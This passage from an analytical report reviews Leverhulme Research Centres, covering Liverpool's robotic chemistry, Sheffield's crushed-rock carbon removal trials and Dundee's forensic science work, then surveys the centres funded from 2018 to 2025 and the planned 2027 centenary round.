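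Later robotic systems relied on software to make more of the decisions. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Tianwei Dai, Cooper and colleagues (2024) used mobile robots to carry out reactions and take the products to two different instruments. Software combined the measurements, selected the reactions that had worked well enough to continue with, and had the successful ones repeated as a check. Chemists could still use the same instruments, so a laboratory would not have to be rebuilt around the robots.

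Liverpool's bid was about designing materials at the atomic scale by computer. The centre did work on this, but it became best known for automating experiments. The 2020 robot was useful largely because atomic-scale calculations could not predict how a complicated mixture would behave. A funder that values originality should probably be pleased with this change, which might have been harder under a five-year grant tied to the original plan.

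The Trust paid for only part of this. The work took place alongside the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million facility that the university created with Unilever. The Trust does not fund buildings. According to KQ Liverpool's *University of Liverpool unveils plans to establish UK’s flagship AI-driven materials discovery*, the Factory has brought in more than £120 million in competitive grants.

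### Sheffield's crushed rock

Sheffield narrowed its broad promise to the specific question of whether farmers could remove carbon dioxide from the air by spreading crushed rock on their fields. Rocks such as basalt react with carbon dioxide and water as they break down, which carries the carbon into the soil and eventually the ocean. Crushing the rock speeds this up. The breakdown also releases nutrients that crops can use.

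The main field trial ran from 2016 to 2020 on an Illinois farm that alternated maize and soybeans. Each autumn for four years, Beerling and colleagues spread 50 tonnes of crushed basalt per hectare. They estimated how much of the rock had reacted from the calcium and magnesium it had lost. *Enhanced weathering in the US Corn Belt delivers carbon removal with agronomic benefits* (2024) reports that, based on this estimate, each hectare could remove 10.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the four years, give or take 3.8 tonnes. Crop yields rose by 12–16%.

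At that rate it takes about 19 tonnes of rock to remove one tonne of carbon dioxide, although rock left in the soil may go on reacting. Crushing and transporting the rock also produces emissions. The removal figure is indirect, because calcium and magnesium that leave the rock can be held up in the soil before they have stored carbon permanently. The crop result is more straightforward, and might persuade farmers to use the rock even if it removes less carbon than estimated.

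*Transforming US agriculture for carbon removal with enhanced weathering* (2025), by Beerling's group, estimates that the method could remove 160–300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year across the United States by 2050, or roughly 3–6% of the country's current emissions. This projection comes from a model and depends on the uncertain field measurements. A review in a Nature journal, *Uncertainties of enhanced rock weathering for climate-change mitigation* (2026), calls for assessments of individual sites and long-term monitoring from the land to the ocean.

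The centre also ran trials in Malaysian Borneo. The British trials had their own grant of £4.7 million from UKRI and the government's business department in 2021, according to the University of Sheffield's *Externally funded research*. They cover sites in mid-Wales, Devon and Hertfordshire. The Leverhulme Trust did not pay for them, but its centre probably helped to win the grant because it had already assembled the team and methods.

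### Dundee and the evidence in court

When Dundee won its award, The Courier described forensic science as "in crisis", with gaps in the research behind even familiar techniques such as fingerprinting. Niamh Nic Daéid, who succeeded Black as director, spoke of "great concern" that much forensic evidence used in court lacked a robust scientific basis (University of Dundee, 2019).

Finding a fibre or a fragment of glass on a suspect's coat proves little unless the court knows how easily such traces pass between people and how long they stay on clothing. Researchers had studied this in many small experiments with different methods, so the results were hard to combine. Hervé Ménard, Nic Daéid and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a standard experiment, set out in *Creation of a universal experimental protocol for the investigation of transfer and persistence of trace evidence*. A researcher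 presses cloth carrying a fluorescent powder against clean cloth, using a set weight for a set time. Photographs under ultraviolet light then show how many particles have moved, and later photographs show how many remain. The equipment is cheap, so laboratories anywhere can add to the same body of data. Because the powder is only a substitute for real traces, courts will still need evidence about actual fibres and glass.

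A more recent Dundee-led study of communication between investigators found that undocumented conversations, inconsistent terms and unnecessary background information can all undermine an investigation, according to Scottish Legal News' *Dundee study warns communication can undermine criminal investigations*. For instance, a fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may judge an unclear print differently. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme, not the Trust, funded this project. The centre had also attracted £15 million, more than its original award, through the Tay Cities Deal, a regional investment programme, in 2019.

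Both projects address the weaknesses the centre set out to fix, but neither shows that courts now handle forensic evidence differently, as they would have to if the "inertia" of 2015 had ended.

### What happened as the awards ended

The Trust does not normally give a centre a follow-on grant, so each university had to decide what to keep and how to fund it. Liverpool was in the best position. Cooper already co-led a £12 million national hub on AI for chemistry with Kim Jelfs of Imperial. In June 2026 the university won £23.7 million of public money for two projects, according to Science in Parliament's *University of Liverpool Secures £23.7 Million to Accelerate AI Innovation*. One of them, AIM-HI, will help companies use AI in materials chemistry. It is unclear whether the Leverhulme centre will keep its name, but its line of research is well funded.

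The Trust is funding Sheffield again, this time for a project in which Beerling is leading work with researchers at Yale and the Georgia Institute of Technology to track carbon removal with computer models and AI, replacing most of the expensive soil tests. The University of Sheffield's *New digital framework to help farmers unlock gigaton-scale atmospheric carbon dioxide removal* says that current monitoring is too complex and costly for commercial use. After ten years, measuring the carbon remains one of the main obstacles. The new grant has a much narrower purpose than the centre did, which may be why the Trust made it.

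Cambridge has announced neither an end date for its award nor an extension. Ten years from the launch would be October 2026, but the money may last longer because Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most research posts to start only in April 2017. The university has absorbed part of the centre through its teaching posts and the institute. It is looking for donors and partner companies to support the rest, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Company funding could be awkward because the centre studies how companies should behave.

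The University of Dundee planned to close its centre and, in early 2025, told around 24 staff that their jobs were at risk. The university was facing a £30 million budget shortfall, but it described the move as normal at the end of a large grant. Michael Marra, a former deputy director of the centre who had become a member of the Scottish Parliament, objected that the university paid some of those staff. The Courier reported that he also doubted whether the process was lawful. The dispute shows that a post the university funds as a contribution in kind can still depend on the grant if managers treat the centre as a single project.

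The centre was still active in the last month of its grant. Scotland's former chief prosecutor gave its annual lecture on 7 July 2026, and the University of Dundee's *Forensic science research degrees* listed PhD places there with start dates as late as May 2027. That makes immediate closure look less likely, but advertising places is only a small commitment, and the university had cut its workforce by 675 in less than two years.

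## The centres funded since 2018 and the round planned for 2027

Since the first four centres, the Trust has funded nine more, three in each of the 2018, 2021 and 2025 rounds. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025) quotes Anna Vignoles, the Trust's director, who put the funding at £100 million for the first ten centres and £30 million for the three newest.

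| Round | Centre | Lead institution | First director | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Anthropocene Biodiversity | York | Chris Thomas | What causes gains in biodiversity, as well as losses, on a planet that humans are changing? |
| 2018 | Demographic Science | Oxford | Melinda Mills | How can other sciences improve the study of populations? |
| 2018 | Wildfires, Environment and Society | Imperial | Apostolos Voulgarakis | What drives wildfires, and how can people predict and manage them? |
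| 2021 | Holobiont | Imperial | Thomas Bell | How do organisms and their microbes support each other? |
| 2021 | Nature Recovery | Oxford | Yadvinder Malhi | How can societies halt and reverse the loss of nature? |
| 2021 | Life in the Universe | Cambridge | Didier Queloz | How did life begin, what is it, and how common is it? |
| 2025 | Algorithmic Life | Durham | Louise Amoore | How do we wish to live with algorithms? |
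| 2025 | Humanity and Space | Leicester | Andrew Futter | How do people shape space exploration, and how does it shape them? |
| 2025 | Research on Slavery in War | King's College London, with Nottingham | Maeve Ryan | How does slavery take root in wars, and can researchers forecast it? |

### Wildfires and the 2018 round

Research Professional News reported the 2018 awards on 11 January 2019. Of the three topics, wildfires are probably the clearest case for combining disciplines, because they depend on both climate and human behaviour. Farmers use fire to clear land. Governments that try to prevent every fire let dead wood and undergrowth build up, which makes later fires larger. A model based only on weather and vegetation would leave out both effects.

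The centre therefore brings together physical and social scientists from Imperial, King's College London, Reading and Royal Holloway. The University of Reading's *World’s first global wildfire research centre launches with £10m funding* (2019) describes what its own team, led by Sandy Harrison, planned to contribute. The team would document fires from hundreds of thousands of years ago, including periods when humans had almost no influence on them. This gives researchers a baseline for how fire responds to climate alone, which they can compare with the present to estimate the human effect. The comparison can't be exact, because the vegetation was also different. The team would also study how people use fire to manage land today, particularly in the tropics, and help build models of fire risk for northern forests, tropical peatlands and the edges of towns.

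Demographic Science draws on an even wider range of subjects. Mills planned to bring together demographers, sociologists, economists, criminologists, historians, molecular geneticists and marketing researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Centre for Demographic Science to launch with £10m from Leverhulme Trust*. She called it the first Leverhulme centre in the social sciences. Nuffield College promised £750,000 over ten years, plus space in a refurbished building. The centre's later total of £14.3 million implies at least £4.3 million on top of the Leverhulme grant, so either Nuffield eventually gave much more than it promised, or the total includes the value of things like the space.

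Most research on biodiversity concerns its decline, but at York, Thomas also wanted to study the "neglected" processes that increase it. The university listed twelve departments that could contribute, including English, philosophy and computer science.

### The holobiont and the 2021 round

A holobiont is a plant or animal together with the microbes that live in or on it. Bell argues that the two should be studied as one system because the host often cannot do without the microbes. For example, high temperatures drive out microbes that corals need, and the corals may then die.

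Dunning's *New £10m centre to explore links between organisms and their microbiomes* describes a two-stage plan. The researchers would first map which microbes live with which hosts, producing a "tree of life" for holobionts, and then apply the map to practical problems. One team would study how pesticides affect bees' microbes, and another whether skin microbes protect some amphibians from a deadly fungus. In farming, biologists might find root microbes that help a crop take in nutrients, and bioengineers could try to improve the partnership so that the crop needs less fertiliser.

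The Holobiont centre combines Imperial's faculties of natural sciences, engineering and medicine with nine outside partners, among them the Natural History Museum and Kew Gardens. Their skills are varied, but nearly all are scientific. In the 2021 call, which Bournemouth University copied for its staff, the Trust had hoped for bids that included the social sciences and humanities "authentically" and were not framed mainly in terms of physical and life science. Judging by its launch announcement, the centre did little to meet this hope.

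The other two winners came closer. Queloz, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics, leads a centre that includes philosophers and members of Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity alongside astronomers, chemists and zoologists. One of its four research themes is what "life" means, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge launches new Leverhulme Centre for Life in the Universe*. The astronomers, too, need some idea of what counts as life before they can look for signs of it on other planets.

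Nature Recovery planned long-term experiments around Oxford and case studies in the Scottish Highlands, Ghana, Malaysia and Peru. Oxford Sparks' *Leverhulme Trust awards £10 million to new Oxford nature recovery centre* adds that the centre would work with partners in finance to test new ways of paying for restoration. Oxford committed £5 million of its own, equal to half the Trust's grant, according to the University of Oxford's 2022 piece of the same title.

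### Algorithmic life at Durham

Amoore is a political geographer who has written about the ethics of machine learning and the politics of borders and biometrics. Her centre, the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, starts from the idea that people and algorithms shape each other. Algorithms learn patterns from data about people, and those patterns affect decisions about welfare, immigration and healthcare. As people work with algorithms, they adapt their ideas of knowledge and even of what it means to be human. The centre argues that nobody yet understands well what form this takes or what its consequences are.

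Military targeting, one of the centre's subjects, illustrates the argument. Suppose software ranks possible targets and an officer approves one. People chose the data the software learned from, and the officer judges the target partly by what the software displays, so it may be impossible to separate the human's decision from the machine's. A rule that a human must approve every strike could then offer less protection than it appears to. A lawyer studying this needs to know how the software ranks targets, and a computer scientist needs to know what the law counts as a decision.

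Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at Edinburgh, leads this work on decisions, one of four research clusters. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, Durham University* lists the others as data, publics (including public resistance to algorithms) and forms of life (covering literary, media and scientific practices). The centre also has four thematic programmes: generativity, image and language, synthetic worlds, and being human. Durham's partners are York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke University in North Carolina, and each institution leads a major theme.

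Durham University launched the centre in 2025 and planned its first recruitment call for that October. The centre then advertised seven research fellowships at assistant professor level, with a deadline of 30 January 2026 (Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Call for fellows*), so the fellows can have been in post for only a few months. An exchange programme lets fellows work at the partner institutions, which should help to keep the clusters from becoming separate local projects. The centre has also invited academics from elsewhere to apply for visiting fellowships in 2026–27, to work on a specific project at Durham or a partner institution.

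Its members come from all four of Durham's faculties, and the doctoral projects show how broadly they intend to define the subject. The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Funded PhD Opportunities* proposes one project on how machine translation changes meaning. Another, far removed from decisions about welfare, asks whether biological molecules are tiny machines that AI tools could help researchers to understand and "break".

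This breadth is the plan's main weakness. Almost any study of AI in society will find that people and algorithms influence each other to some extent, so the centre will need to show where the influence is large and what difference it makes. It also has to distinguish itself from Cambridge's AI centre, which already studies trust, justice and democracy. The Trust forbids duplication, so it presumably accepted that Durham's focus on how algorithms change knowledge and judgement was different enough, or considered that Cambridge's award was nearing its end.

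### Space and slavery

Leicester's centre also applies the humanities and social sciences to a subject that scientists and engineers have dominated. Futter, whose background is in international politics, asks who should govern activity in space, who will benefit from it, and how living there might affect people's sense of identity. The centre is at Space Park Leicester, where historians and lawyers can talk to engineers. In the University of Leicester's *Understanding what it means to be human in the new space age* (2026), Futter describes seminars where one person explains why an idea is technically impossible and another raises its political or ethical implications.

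Space Park Leicester's *University of Leicester receives record £10m funding to establish Leverhulme Centre* announces 42 new research positions. If £7.5 million to £10 million paid for these positions, each would have about £180,000 to £240,000, enough for three to four years of a postdoc at £60,000 a year. Most of the 42 researchers will therefore not be there at the same time. Futter expects more than 20 researchers once all the doctoral students have arrived.

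The third centre brings together two established groups, the School of Security Studies at King's and Nottingham's Rights Lab, which studies modern slavery. King's College London's *New £10m centre to improve understanding of the role of slavery* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of recent armed conflicts have involved some form of slavery. Historians will examine how armed groups have used it, while specialists in digital humanities and data science work on forecasting. The forecasting could be very useful to aid agencies if it works, but slavery is so common in war that a forecast of it in every conflict would already be right about nine times out of ten. A useful system would have to meet the harder test of predicting when and where slavery will appear, and in what form.

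### What the 2024 call asked for

All three centres from the 2025 round are in the humanities and social sciences. In the previous two rounds, five of the six awards went to environmental or other natural sciences, and the sixth went to Demographic Science.

Accounts differ on whether the Trust intended this, but the text of the call, which Bournemouth University reproduced, largely supports Durham University's description of the round as focusing on the social sciences, arts and humanities. The Trust Board was looking for applications "strongly led by the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences", and left the topic open "within this framework". Research Professional News reported "no thematic restrictions" when the call opened, which was correct about topics but left out the restriction on disciplines. Applicants could choose any eligible topic, but a bid led by chemists would have had little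 chance.

The Trust tried encouragement before it imposed the restriction. Smith (2017) reported in *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding* that the 2018 competition had no limits on subject, although Kent told its applicants that the Trust was keen to involve the social sciences and humanities. The Trust then said in the 2021 call that it hoped for such bids, but it chose three centres led by scientists. The trustees probably concluded that encouragement was not enough.

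The humanities were not competing against science-led bids in 2025, so the results do not show that they had become more competitive. The 2027 round will be a better test. The Trust has told the University of Glasgow that it does not intend to restrict disciplines, and the University of Bath is telling its teams that they can cover the Trust's full remit.

### Which universities have won

Oxford, Imperial and Cambridge won five of the six awards in 2018 and 2021, and none in 2025. Each has now led two centres, and seven other universities have led one each. Eleven of the 13 awards have gone to members of the Russell Group, an association of 24 large research universities. The other two went to Leicester and to Dundee, the only winner outside England.

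An anonymous professor commenting on Wonkhe complained that large centres tend to go to the "usual suspects", and that the one-bid limit favours the department with the most political weight. The 2021 round fits the first complaint well, but the 2025 round fits it less well because none of the three lead universities had led a centre before. The restriction on disciplines may explain this, since Imperial, for example, has no humanities faculty to lead a bid. With only three awards, it could also be chance.

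Several winners also built on earlier work. Bell's centre grew out of an existing network on microbes at Imperial, and Queloz's out of a Cambridge initiative on planetary science. Leicester had set up a working group on the human side of space in 2022, two years before the call, according to the University of Leicester's *£1 million funding to support new doctoral research into arts and humanities*. The Trust seems to prefer teams that have already started on their new field. This is a reasonable way to make a ten-year grant less risky, but it means that some of what a centre achieves might have happened without the grant.

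### Extra doctoral students for the 2025 centres

The 2025 centres have also received public money that the Trust's earlier announcements did not include. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of UKRI, invited only these three to apply for doctoral studentships. Each centre could have up to nine students, in three yearly groups of three, for a maximum of 27 overall. Glasgow and other bidders for 2027 cannot assume that the council will repeat the offer.

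Leicester won £1 million for nine students, or about £111,000 each. King's advertised its first three places for October 2026 (King’s College London (2026)). Durham is offering seven studentships for October 2027, three funded by the AHRC and four by the Leverhulme grant.

UKRI's *AHRC doctoral focal awards based at Leverhulme research centres* requires at least half of each student's project to be in the arts and humanities. This could matter at a centre like Durham's, where most of the places might otherwise go to computer science or the social sciences. The AHRC does not pay for administering the studentships, so the centres and their universities have to cover that themselves.

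### Five centres for the centenary

The next round is part of a £100 million fund marking the Trust's centenary, on top of its usual spending. Half is for up to five new centres, which would bring the total to 18. Another £20 million is for doctoral training, £20 million is for the Research Leadership Awards, which help academics to build their first team, and £10 million is for partnerships supporting under-represented groups (Times Higher Education). The Trust expects each centre to support 40 to 50 academics. As at Leicester, a centre's £10 million award cannot pay for that many people for the whole decade.

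Vignoles's main reason for spending the money on centres and people is that curiosity-driven research has become harder to fund. Government funders increasingly want economic or social results soon, while a charity can wait longer. She points out that the value of the flexible research funding that English universities receive has fallen by 15% since 2010. She also argues that centres build research capacity as well as answering questions. She wants academics to propose topics that interest them and "fight it out in the competition", which is closer to the Trust's usual approach than the 2024 call was.

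Vignoles told Times Higher Education that the spending was not "benevolent", because research suggests that the UK gets back £10 for every £1 invested in university research. This is weak support for the centres, since an average across all university research does not show what a £10 million centre returns, and Vignoles calls the benefits of blue-sky work unpredictable. Her argument about patience is better because it doesn't depend on a rate of return that nobody can measure yet.

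The timing is more awkward, because universities under financial strain must contribute to every grant. Vignoles acknowledges this, but presents the fund as a vote of confidence in them. Glasgow's rule of thumb is one university-funded studentship per £1 million. At that rate, five full awards would commit their hosts to about 50, in addition to staff time and space. Another reader of her Wonkhe article warned that universities were increasingly ruling out applications to schemes that do not cover their full costs, such as the Trust's Early Career Fellowships. If they treat centres the same way, the universities with the least money may not bid, even if their ideas are good.
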